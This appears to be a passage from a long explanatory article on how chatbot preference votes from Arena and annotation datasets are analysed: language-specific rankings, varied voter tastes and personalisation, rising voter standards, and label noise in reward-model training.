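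Coverage also rewards overconfidence. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer A to B. An accurate ranking gives A a 60% chance of winning a vote, so it covers none of their votes at a threshold of 65%. A ranking that gives A a 99% chance covers 60% of the votes, and adding one that gives B a 99% chance covers the rest. Any ranking with extreme scores, paired with its exact reverse, likewise covers all the votes in a dataset, whatever the voters prefer.

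Moondra and colleagues searched 389 rankings for the best combination and found five that together covered 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the pooled ranking at the same threshold. Five unrelated rankings would cover about as many, even without such a search. If each has extreme scores and favours the winner of a given vote half the time, the chance that at least one favours the winner is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

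At a threshold of 65%, their algorithm chose rankings for Thai, creative prompts in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, programming in Arabic and specialised knowledge in Romanian. The Thai ranking covers an English speaker's vote if it favours the model that won. The researchers wrote that most users belong to one of five "preference clusters", but voters don't have to belong to a group for its ranking to cover them. The researchers also acknowledge that the data don't identify voters, so the study can't distinguish differences between people from one person's inconsistency.

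### Testing language rankings on new votes

Researchers can test whether a language needs its own ranking by holding back some of its votes, fitting a ranking to the rest and using it to predict those held back. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), for example, holds back a random tenth of its Arena battles. The language's ranking is useful if its log loss on the held-back votes is lower than the pooled ranking's.

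This test penalises overconfidence. If a ranking gives its favourite a 99% chance in every battle and the favourite wins 64% of the time, its average log loss is 1.66, compared with 0.65 for a forecast of 64%. A ranking for a language with few votes would need its scores shrunk towards the pooled scores to do better than the pooled ranking. Researchers could also repeat the test with random groups that match each language in number of votes and pairs of models. Any advantage the language rankings had over the rankings for these groups would come from language.

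*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Arena votes from four language groups and tests its results on held-out data. It replaces the ranking with a lottery, which draws a model at random, with fixed probabilities, to answer each prompt. One version used the pooled votes to find a lottery that no single model would beat on average, and it always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another maximised the lowest win rate in any language group, and it divided the prompts between Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

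On the 20% of votes that the researchers held back, lotteries designed to protect the worst-off language raised its win rate, with a modest loss for the languages that had done best. This improvement is better evidence of real language differences than the gaps in the 389 rankings, because it appeared in held-back votes.

Some of the improvement may come from spreading choices over several models rather than from language. The pooled lottery did about 6 percentage points worse on the held-out votes than on those used to choose it, while the most cautious lottery did only about 2 points worse. A lottery that spreads its choices depends less on errors in any one model's estimated win rate, so it might have done better on new votes even if language made no difference. Applying the same method to random groups of equal size would show how much of the gain came from language.

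Khalaf and colleagues also found that, for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two random voters from different language groups would come from groups with opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking in other languages than in English, although Opus was stronger overall. These are the most extreme of many pairs, and groups that are evenly split on a pair will have opposite majorities half the time by chance. The reversals would be more convincing if they also appeared in the held-out votes.

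A precise ranking for a single language is possible with enough votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a government-backed French arena. Each model has about 2,400 votes on average, which gives a margin of error of about 15 Elo points. For the 52 models in the language study, a margin of 30 points would take about 15,000 votes in each language.

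Even a difference that holds up in new votes might not be a difference in taste. If a model writes awkward Polish, Polish speakers will vote against it, and English speakers would do the same if it wrote awkward English. Bilingual voters could help separate differences in taste from differences in answer quality. If the same people preferred Opus in English and Gemini in Polish, the cause would more likely be the quality of the answers than a difference between the groups.

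## How much tastes vary: estimates from 128,000 votes

Few Arena users have voted often enough to produce a reliable personal ranking of chatbots. But researchers can estimate how widely tastes vary without knowing any one person's tastes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, by Andrey Fradkin, Yan Si and Georgios Zervas of Boston University, estimates this variation from 128,317 Arena votes on English prompts from mid-2024 and mid-2025. The researchers then simulated what users would gain from a chatbot that knew their tastes.

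### Personal weights

Style control gives length the same effect on every vote. Fradkin and colleagues instead assume that each voter has personal weights on length, tables, links, accuracy and other qualities:

value of an answer = sum of (voter's weight × amount of each feature) + average appeal of the language model − voter's accuracy weight × cost of errors + noise

The voter picks the answer with the higher value, or rejects both if neither is good enough. Economists call this a random-coefficients model, or mixed logit, and have used it to study demand for cars and breakfast cereals. *MixDPO* (2026) applies the idea to training language models by letting the strength of preferences vary.

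A voter's weight on tables is the average for all voters, plus an adjustment for the prompt and a personal deviation. The adjustment depends on three numbers that summarise the prompt's embedding. The personal deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the fit estimates the curve's standard deviation, not the deviation of any particular voter. If it were zero, everyone would like tables equally.

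The researchers fitted the model to nine-tenths of the votes and kept the rest for testing. They calculated how likely each vote would be for 256 possible voters with different weights, and averaged the results. They then searched for the means and standard deviations of the weights that made the votes as a whole most likely.

### How different pairs reveal the spread

Suppose half of all voters like tables by 2 logits and the other half dislike them by 2 logits. If two answers differ only in that one has a table, the answer with the table wins 88% of votes from the people who like tables and 12% from the others. It wins 50% overall, as it would if nobody cared about tables.

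The two crowds vote differently when one answer is also more accurate. Suppose the extra accuracy is worth 2 logits to everyone, and the more accurate answer has the table. That answer leads by 4 logits among people who like tables and wins 98% of their votes. Among the others, the two effects cancel and it wins 50%, so its overall share is 74%.

| Pair of answers | Share for the first answer if nobody cares about tables | Share if half like tables and half dislike them |
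|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, only the first has a table | 50% | 50% |
| First is more accurate, neither has a table | 88% | 88% |
| First is more accurate, only the first has a table | 88% | 74% |
| First is more accurate, only the second has a table | 88% | 74% |

Divided tastes therefore make accuracy matter less whenever the answers differ in format. This pattern appears even if each person votes only once. Caoui (2025) similarly argues in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that if tastes vary, improving a language model should win it more votes against a similar opponent than against a very different one.

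Votes that reject both answers provide more evidence that tastes vary. Suppose a third of voters reject both answers when neither has a table. When both have tables, 6% of the people who like tables reject both, but 79% of the others do, so the overall rate rises to 43%. A shared dislike of tables would also increase rejections, but then answers with tables would lose to plain ones.

This reasoning assumes that the noise is equally large for every pair. Suppose instead that nobody cares about tables, but a table distracts voters so much that they give accuracy half its usual weight. The more accurate answer would then win 73% of the votes, almost the same as the 74% from a divided crowd. Xing suggests that voters notice formatting more easily than hidden errors, so this is a realistic possibility.

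### A clear average and a wide spread

The table gives some of the estimates for a typical prompt. The third and fourth columns show how often an answer with the feature beats an otherwise identical one without it, for voters one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Feature | Average voter | One standard deviation below | One standard deviation above | Voters who prefer the answer without it |
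|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 60% | 52% | 67% | 9% |
| Table | 54% | 35% | 72% | 42% |
| Emoji | 52% | 29% | 75% | 46% |
| Link | 49% | 17% | 81% | about 52% |

One unit of extra length makes an answer roughly three times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the longer answer, although some people prefer it only slightly. On average, voters also prefer answers with a table, but 42% would rather not have one.

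Voters slightly prefer tables on average, but their tastes vary widely. The average weight is 0.16 logits, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so this preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation between voters is 0.78 logits, nearly five times the average, so a large minority have negative weights, meaning they prefer not to have tables. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce the variation between voters.

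The standard deviation is uncertain, with a margin of about 0.37. If the average stays at 0.16, the share of voters who prefer no table ranges from 35% to 44% across that margin. So if the model is right, a large minority prefers no table regardless of where in that margin the standard deviation falls.

Caoui fitted a similar model to votes from the same two Arena datasets. The published averages and standard deviations imply these shares:

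| Voters who prefer | Fradkin and colleagues | Caoui |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 42% | 40% |
| No emoji | 46% | 47% |
| A shorter answer | 9% | 26% |

The results for length differ partly because Caoui measured it on a different scale. Caoui also had no accuracy scores, so some of the apparent dislike of length may be due to errors in long answers. The agreement on tables and emoji supports the calculations, but the votes overlap too much for it to be independent confirmation.

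Voters differed much less in how strongly they favoured models with high benchmark scores. Caoui likewise found that the value of a model's capabilities varied more between prompts than between people, while the reverse was true of formatting and tone. People seem to disagree more about how a chatbot should present an answer than about how much its capabilities matter.

Letting weights vary across voters and prompts improved forecasts on the test votes, lowering log loss by about 0.016 compared with a model that used the same features with fixed weights. Part of that gain comes from the prompt adjustments. Modeling varied tastes can add only a limited gain because the model has no information about who is voting.

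### How much voters care about accuracy

A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy affected votes more than any other quality, mainly because voters avoided very inaccurate answers. An average voter picks an answer scored 7 over an otherwise identical one scored 3 73% of the time, but picks one scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time.

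The researchers estimate that 16% of voters give accuracy no weight. This estimate depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. When they dropped that assumption, the model fitted the votes equally well with 10% of voters mildly preferring less accurate answers.

A version with three groups of voters fitted better than either of the other two. In it, 35% of voters give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. The votes are good evidence that voters differ in how much weight they give accuracy, but they don't establish that a separate group of 16% ignores it.

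The accuracy scores also contain errors. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, placed answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as GLM 81% of the time, but agreed on only 46% of the answers that GLM placed in the middle band. If GLM wrongly gives the more accurate answer a lower score, a voter who chooses that answer will look indifferent to accuracy. So will a voter who cares about accuracy but can't spot a mistake. The 16% estimates how many people vote as if the judge's scores made no difference, which could be very different from how many don't care about the truth.

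### What knowing the user would be worth

Fradkin and colleagues next created 1,000 simulated users, with weights drawn at random from the estimated distributions. They collected ten language models' answers to 4,916 Arena prompts and used the fitted model to predict which answers each user would prefer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average value. But if each user had to use the same model for every prompt, it would be the best choice for only 47% of users. The other 53% would do better with another model, most often Grok 4 (16%) or DeepSeek V3 (14%).

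Much of this variation comes from tastes for models rather than for visible features of their answers. With only the tastes for model attributes, the best model would differ from Gemini for 47% of users, compared with 27% with only the tastes for style. One of these model attributes is the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Voters can't see its size, and Caoui notes that it rarely matters in Arena's mostly short conversations. An apparent taste for large context windows probably reflects some other quality those models share.

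The researchers then compared several methods of choosing an answer against a baseline of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some methods choose from ten finished answers, and others choose a model in advance. Choosing the same answer as the baseline counts as half a win.

| Method | Win rate against always using Gemini |
|---|---|
| **After seeing ten answers** | |
| Ten models, best answer for the average user | 54% |
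| Ten models, best answer for this user | 65% |
| Ten Gemini answers, best for the average user | 56% |
| Ten Gemini answers, best for this user | 61% |
| **Before seeing any answers** | |
| Predict from the prompt alone | 50% |
| One model per user, with tastes fully known | 55% |
| Predict from the prompt and 40 of the user's votes | 54% |

Knowing the user raised the win rate from 54% to 65%. Measured in logits, the average gain over Gemini rose from 0.25 to 0.81, so knowing the user accounted for 69% of the 0.81. This percentage would be lower if the three numbers describing each prompt left out much of what the user wanted on that occasion.

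The 65% doesn't measure how much users gain from having different models. Ten answers from Gemini alone gave about two thirds of the same gain in logits, because one model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot. For example, a user who likes short answers benefits if one of Gemini's ten happens to be short.

Generating ten answers to use one takes a lot of compute, and choosing in advance gave much smaller gains. The 50% for predictions from the prompt alone is low compared with the results of Prompt-to-Leaderboard's routers, which beat the best single model in real Arena votes. Fradkin and colleagues trained their predictor on fewer than 5,000 prompts, so the result probably understates how much can be predicted from a prompt.

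### Learning a user's tastes from votes

A real chatbot would have to learn each user's tastes. In the simulation, it starts by treating a new user as a random draw from the estimated population. After every vote, it revises its estimate of that user's tastes using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence.

As a simplified example of the updating, suppose a user either likes tables by 1 logit or dislikes them by 1 logit, with equal probability. Someone who likes them picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 73% of the time, and someone who dislikes them does so 27% of the time. Each vote for a table therefore multiplies the odds that the user likes tables by 73/27, or about 2.7, and each vote against divides the odds by the same number.

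| User's votes | Odds that the user likes tables | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 for a table | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 7 for, 3 against | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Real votes are less informative because the answers differ in many ways at once. Tables also appeared in only 6% of the Arena answers, so 40 votes on ordinary pairs would include about five answers with a table. With so little evidence, the learning process shrinks a user's estimated tastes towards the average.

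In each round of the simulation, the chatbot showed the answer it predicted the user would like best beside an answer from another, randomly chosen model. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 53% before any votes to 60% after 40. It closed 29% of the gap in logits between choosing for the average user and choosing with exact knowledge of the user's tastes after 10 votes, and 58% after 40.

When the simulated users voted on random pairs, the correlation between their estimated and true tastes after 40 votes averaged only 0.39. That is too low for an accurate profile, but a chatbot can still choose better answers if it detects a user's strongest preferences.

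The simulation is a favourable test because the chatbot has the exact distribution of tastes across the population, and the users choose according to the same formula that it uses to learn. In Ryan and colleagues' test on real Arena votes, adding a user's history barely improved the best reward model.

### Telling a model what the user likes

A simpler way to personalise answers is to state the user's tastes in the prompt. For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest style preferences into up to four instructions, such as keeping answers short or leaving out emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with each user's instructions.

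The answers written with instructions describing the user had a predicted win rate of 68% against Gemini's ordinary answers, compared with 65% for the best of ten models' answers on the same prompts and users. The instructions helped only the users they described, and the same answers won 49% for the average user. Combining the two methods, by choosing among ordinary and personalised answers from six models, raised the win rate to 77%.

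Stating tastes in the prompt also takes less compute, since it needs only one answer. It still works when the tastes are learned from votes. Instructions based on 40 simulated votes gave 63% of the gain, measured in logits, that instructions based on true tastes gave.

But no person judged any of these answers. If the fitted model estimates that a user strongly prefers links, the instructions tell Gemini to include them, and the same fitted model then gives the answer a higher score for having them. The experiment is good evidence that Gemini follows the instructions, but it can't show that people would prefer the results. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and a link raises the score whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing to anyone, the instructions would win 61% and choosing among ten models would win 64%.

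### Do the tastes last?

All these gains depend on tastes that persist from one prompt to the next. But Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so their estimates can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's reactions between votes.

The estimated standard deviation for links is 1.5 logits, larger than for any other feature, and some of it probably comes from differences between prompts rather than between people. Suppose half of all prompts ask for sources, and everyone's weight on links is +1.5 logits for those prompts and −1.5 for the rest. Everyone would have the same tastes, but the weights would have a standard deviation of 1.5 across votes. If the fitted model's prompt adjustments missed any of this variation, the model would count it as a difference between people.

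The next table shows how this would change the findings on tables. It keeps the average weight at 0.16 and the total standard deviation at 0.78, and varies the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. The last column shows the average gain from giving each user the format they usually prefer instead of giving everyone a table.

| Share of the variance that lasts | Users who usually prefer no table | Gain from personalising, in logits |
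|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 39% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.04 |
| None | 0% | 0 |

If half of the variance lasts, nearly as many people prefer answers without tables, but the gain from personalising falls by more than a third. It is therefore safer to conclude that a minority has the opposite taste than to rely on the predicted gain from serving it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes on any single pair can't separate lasting disagreement from noise, as the three imaginary crowds illustrated. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that users' hidden preferences can't be recovered if each user makes only a limited number of two-way choices, no matter how many users there are. Fradkin and colleagues get around these limits by comparing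 many kinds of pairs and by making assumptions about the noise and the shape of the distributions. They tested their method on artificial votes generated from their own model, and it recovered the larger standard deviations to within 5% on average. So the method works when its assumptions hold, but real votes may not satisfy them.

Repeat votes from the same people would directly test whether differences in taste last. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, the gap measures lasting differences. If all the estimated variation in the taste for tables is lasting, two votes by one person on pairs of responses that differ only in whether they include a table should agree about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for two different people. If none of it is lasting, both figures should be 50%. About 1,000 pairs of repeat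 votes would measure the same-person rate to within 3 percentage points. Each person's two votes should be on different prompts, because someone who chooses the table twice for the same prompt may just think it suits that prompt.

Voluntary voting could also distort the estimates. Suppose a table makes an answer more appealing by 1 logit to half of users and less appealing by 1 logit to the other half, so that an answer with a table would win 50% of the votes if everyone voted. If the people who like tables are twice as likely as the others to vote when they see one, it will win 58%. Fradkin and colleagues assume that the distribution of tastes among people who vote is the same whatever answers they see. To test this assumption, researchers would have to ask a random sample of users to judge every pair they saw. Repeat votes from people who choose to vote would not be enough.

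## Changing voters: 1.26 million votes on unchanged models

Even people with lasting tastes may become harder to please as chatbots improve. When users complain that a chatbot has got worse, sometimes its developer has changed it, but they may also have become used to better answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 for signs of rising standards. For the same pairs of unchanged models, voters rejected both answers more and more often. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

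### Keeping the models fixed

A developer can update a model without changing its name, so Chen and colleagues limited their data to 33 dated versions that developers describe as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models whose trained parameters are public. They left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model. Voters compared the remaining 106 models in 2,231 different pairings and cast 1,260,967 votes.

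The researchers compared votes on the same pair of models at different times, because site-wide totals can hide a change in how people vote. Suppose voters reject both answers 25% of the time for weak pairs and 10% for strong pairs, and both rates then rise by 5 percentage points. If strong pairs meanwhile grow from 20% to 80% of all battles, the overall rate falls from 22% to 18%.

Something similar happened on Arena. The average model of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in August 2024, up from 19.4% in May 2023.

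If verdicts on a pair of unchanged models shift, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the way the site runs the models. To track voters, Chen and colleagues used a code that Arena derives from each visitor's network address. The code can link votes cast months apart, but it identifies a connection rather than a person, so people who share an office connection look like one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work looks like two.

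### More rejections, the same winners

The table shows the average share of each verdict and how many percentage points it changed per month for the same pair. The last row covers only votes with a winner, on pairs whose scores differ by at least 20 Elo points.

| Verdict | Average | Monthly change, May 2023 to August 2024 | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
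| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of wins | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The 95% margin on the 1.71 is about 0.35. During 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in total, while the stronger model's share of wins changed by no more than 1.9 points.

The comparisons were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people voted, and then partly recovered. The 2024 figure is also an average, so opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

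The size of the rise in "both are bad" votes is less certain than its direction. 92% of the votes were from 2024, and few pairs of models stayed on the site for long. Among pairs that people judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every one of these pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Month-by-month estimates show a total rise of 17.8 points over the whole period, or about 1.2 a month. A rate between 1 and 2 points a month fits all these results.

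### A rising threshold

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A voter perceives a quality in each answer and has a threshold for what is acceptable:

both are bad, if the better answer's quality is below the threshold

the better answer wins, otherwise

Suppose a voter sees answers of quality 6 and 5. The voter picks the first answer if their threshold is 4 and rejects both if it is 7, but no threshold makes the second answer win.

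A higher threshold could still change the stronger model's share of wins, because it changes which battles have a winner. Whether it does depends on how perceived quality varies. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if each answer's quality varies around its model's score according to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve. With this distribution, knowing how good the better answer is tells us nothing about which model wrote it. The stronger model's share of wins then stays exactly the same at any threshold. If a and b are the two models' strengths (e raised to their scores) and r is the threshold:

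chance that both are bad = e^(−(a + b) × e^(−r))

The next table uses a model A that is twice as strong as B, with strengths of 2 and 1, and leaves out ties.

| Threshold | Both are bad | A wins | B wins | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 17% | 55% | 28% | 67% |
| 0.94 | 31% | 46% | 23% | 67% |

With the ordinary bell curve that Thurstone used, A's share of wins would rise by about one percentage point, too little for Chen and colleagues to detect.

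The second row would look the same if the threshold had stayed at 0.53 and voters had started noticing more flaws, lowering the perceived quality of every answer by 0.41. The votes can't show whether voters raised their standards or read more closely, and Chen and colleagues count both as becoming pickier.

The drift can still affect scores, depending on how analysts treat rejections. In their ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Under that rule, A's lead would shrink from 99 Elo points in the first row to 81 in the second. A wins the same share of decisive votes in both rows, so using only those votes gives a lead of 120 points in each.

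### The same voters and new arrivals

Online ratings of a product often fall over time because early buyers are more enthusiastic than later ones. If the same thing had happened on Arena, verdicts would have become harsher overall even though no individual voter had become harsher. The table shows three tests of this, all for unchanged pairs.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" | 95% margin |
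|---|---|---|
| Same voter code, over at least a month | 1.90 points | 0.3 |
| Same voter code on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 points | 1.3 |
| Each code's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points | 0.3 |

The first row covers 24,508 codes, which are 6% of voters but cast 29% of the votes. The second row is the strictest test, but it covers only 1,292 codes. These two rows suggest that individual voters became harsher, and the third suggests that later newcomers started with higher standards than earlier ones.

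Network addresses don't reliably separate existing voters from new ones. If new people start using an office connection, their votes count as changes in an existing voter, while an experienced visitor with a new address counts as a newcomer. The tests are good evidence that the rise didn't come only from a change in who visited the site, but they can't measure precisely how much came from each source.

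Practice on Arena explains only a small part of the rise. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier votes, the first figure in the table fell from 1.90 to 1.50. Voters also did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. When the better model in the previous battle scored 100 Elo points higher, the rate of "both are bad" votes in the next battle changed by −0.11 points, with a margin of 0.18. If better models raise people's standards, the effect seems to build gradually.

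### Harder prompts and changes to the site

Adjusting for language, programming, mathematics and seven difficulty labels, in case people had also started asking harder questions, reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The trend was 1.30 on easy English prompts and positive in each of the seven most common languages, ranging from 1.52 in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

These adjustments are rough because the public record doesn't include the prompts. A complexity label, for instance, can miss a question that is unusually difficult for models. The most direct check, which uses prompts that many people submitted, found a trend of 1.61, but with a margin of 1.9 it could have been zero.

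Chen and colleagues also calculated how much unrecorded features of the prompts could affect the trend. The recorded features, including the length of the conversation, explained 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair and left a trend of 1.57. If a complete description of the prompts could explain 10% of the variation, and its unrecorded part distorted the trend as much as the recorded part did, the true trend would be about 1.0. It would reach zero only if a complete description could explain 23%. Prompt-to-Leaderboard's forecasts show that prompts contain a lot of information about votes, so harder prompts could plausibly account for some of the rise.

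Even a model with fixed parameters can answer differently if the site changes the model's instructions or its limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for changes in answer length, and only eight were steady. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, grew by about 6% a month. In battles between two steady models, the trend was 1.16 points a month, so such changes may explain part of the rise but probably not all of it.

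The researchers found 56 changes to the code of Arena's voting page. The estimated trend was 2.61 points a month when they allowed for a jump at each of the 11 largest changes, and 1.03 when they allowed for one at each of the 56. The jumps at the 11 largest changes averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as jumps on other dates chosen for comparison.

A much larger jump came on 7 August 2024, a week before the data end, when "both are bad" votes rose by about 9 points and daily traffic rose by 29%. A different crowd of visitors is a more natural explanation for such a sudden change than gradually rising standards. Excluding that week, the trend was 1.56.

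The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61. The voters probably account for a good part of it, although no check holds the person, the prompt and the answers fixed at once.

### Correcting for a shared drift

Eighteen of the unchanged models had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For 17 of them, "both are bad" votes became significantly more common. Someone tracking only one of these models might have concluded that it was getting worse.

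Chen and colleagues corrected each model's figures using battles between other unchanged models. Suppose the rejection rate in one model's battles rises from 15% to 25% over six months, while the rate in battles between the others rises by 9 points. Subtracting those 9 points leaves a rise of 1 point that could be specific to the model.

This correction reduced the average trend across the 18 models from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Most of the drift was therefore shared across models. The correction would also remove the effect of harder prompts if they affected all models equally, so this result doesn't prove that the voters changed. The cause matters less to a company that only wants to know whether its own model has got worse.

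More votes can't replace such a correction, because the bias from a drift that voters share doesn't shrink as votes accumulate. Shared changes also make a trend less certain than you would expect from the number of votes. When Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affected all votes in the same week, the standard error on their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18, because the data contain more than a million votes but cover only 68 weeks.

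When voters compare two answers side by side, a change in their judgment cancels out without any correction if it affects both answers equally. For example, if a voter becomes stricter and takes 0.41 off the perceived quality of both answers, the difference between them stays the same. But if voters come to prefer longer answers, the change doesn't cancel out, and models that write at length will gain on the others.

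LMArena's method of keeping scores comparable over time has the same limit. Each time LMArena recalculates the ranking, it gives one unchanged model, Mixtral-8x7B, a score of 1,114. This fixes the zero point of the scale, but other models' scores can still rise or fall relative to Mixtral's when voters' tastes change.

For a stricter check, Chen and colleagues suggest showing voters the same saved answers to the same prompts in different periods. They also recommend asking voters which answer in each pair is better and whether each one is acceptable. A platform could then report satisfaction both with and without the correction, since users whose needs have grown really are less satisfied with an old model.

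### Voters since August 2024

The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line during the study (its correlation with date was 0.99). Chen and colleagues therefore can't tell whether better models raised voters' standards or something else changed over the same months. Data from a longer period in which progress sped up or slowed down would help separate the two explanations.

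A later fall in "both are bad" votes doesn't show that voters' standards stopped rising. Caoui reports that these made up 18.8% of votes on English prompts in June to August 2024 and 11.4% in April to July 2025. These shares cover all models, and the models had improved, perhaps faster than standards rose. From 2023 to 2024, the overall share had barely changed even though rejections of the same pairs rose sharply.

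The prompts and the site had changed too. Mathematics prompts fell from 11.3% to 4.1% of the English battles. In May 2025, LMArena launched a new interface that let visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then received an earlier answer as context. About 30% of the votes it analysed from April to July came from these continued conversations, which had no equivalent in the 2024 data.

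Researchers also cannot repeat the test on individual voters, because the 2025 data identify users only within a single session. A new test would need votes on models that were already on the site in 2024 and a way to recognise returning voters. LMArena did find that the effects of length and formatting on votes were fairly stable during 2025. This suggests that voters' style preferences changed little over those months, though their standards may have changed.

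## Reward models trained on pooled votes: what the average means

Chatbot users can't choose which votes shaped a model, though they can pick a different model from the one Arena ranks first. Developers usually train a reward model on those votes by minimising the same log loss as a Bradley–Terry fit. They then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, so its training has to combine conflicting votes into a single score.

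### How often annotators agree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels, and reported on them in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference in ratings as a preference.

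Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. Agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

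The researchers read samples of the disagreements and listed the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. The table shows the most common causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

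Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The causes are plausible, but nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again. Someone who picks the longer answer today may pick the shorter one next week, as many people did in the three-day repeat test described earlier. The table is therefore better evidence of what annotators disagreed about than of whether they would keep disagreeing.

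Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a three-to-two split is recorded the same way as a five-to-zero vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 labels and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 where they were strongly divided. Standard reward models trained on every individual label also failed to distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

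### Wrong labels and limited data

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how much wrong labels harm training. They had a language model write pairs of answers, and treated the scores of a larger reward model as the truth so that every pair had a correct label. They then labelled the pairs with a chosen rate of error, trained the language model on these labels, and measured how often its new answers scored higher than its old ones.

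When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. When more than 40% were wrong, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

Random errors should cancel in a large enough dataset, since 55 right labels still outnumber 45 wrong ones. The number of votes needed rises steeply as the noise approaches 50%, though, and a training set has a limited size. The last column below shows how many independent votes on one pair would make the majority right about 95% of the time.

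| Wrong labels | Right minus wrong, per 100 labels | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 3 |
| 20% | 60 | 5 |
| 30% | 40 | 15 |
| 40% | 20 | 65 |
| 45% | 10 | 270 |

Reward models rarely have that many votes on one pair, but votes on similar pairs partly act as repeats, as they do for Prompt-to-Leaderboard. Going from 20% to 30% noise triples the data needed, and going from 30% to 40% more than quadruples it. With the same amount of data, each further ten points of noise does more damage than the last, the pattern Gao and colleagues found.

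They estimate the noise in real training data at 20% to 40%. They base this range partly on the finding that crowd workers disagreed with experts on 19% to 37% of comparisons in MT-bench. Counting every such disagreement as an error is reasonable for a mathematics question, but not when the expert likes long answers and the worker likes short ones.

Gao and colleagues also found that dropping low-confidence labels helped against some kinds of noise. On real votes, the same filter could remove many of the pairs where people's tastes differ.

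### Pooled votes and the Borda count

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes produces a single ranking even when people differ in lasting ways. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this ranking orders the options by Borda count, an option's average chance of beating the other options, if voters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each option any score. This holds whatever makes the votes differ, including "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the model, such as the voter's identity.

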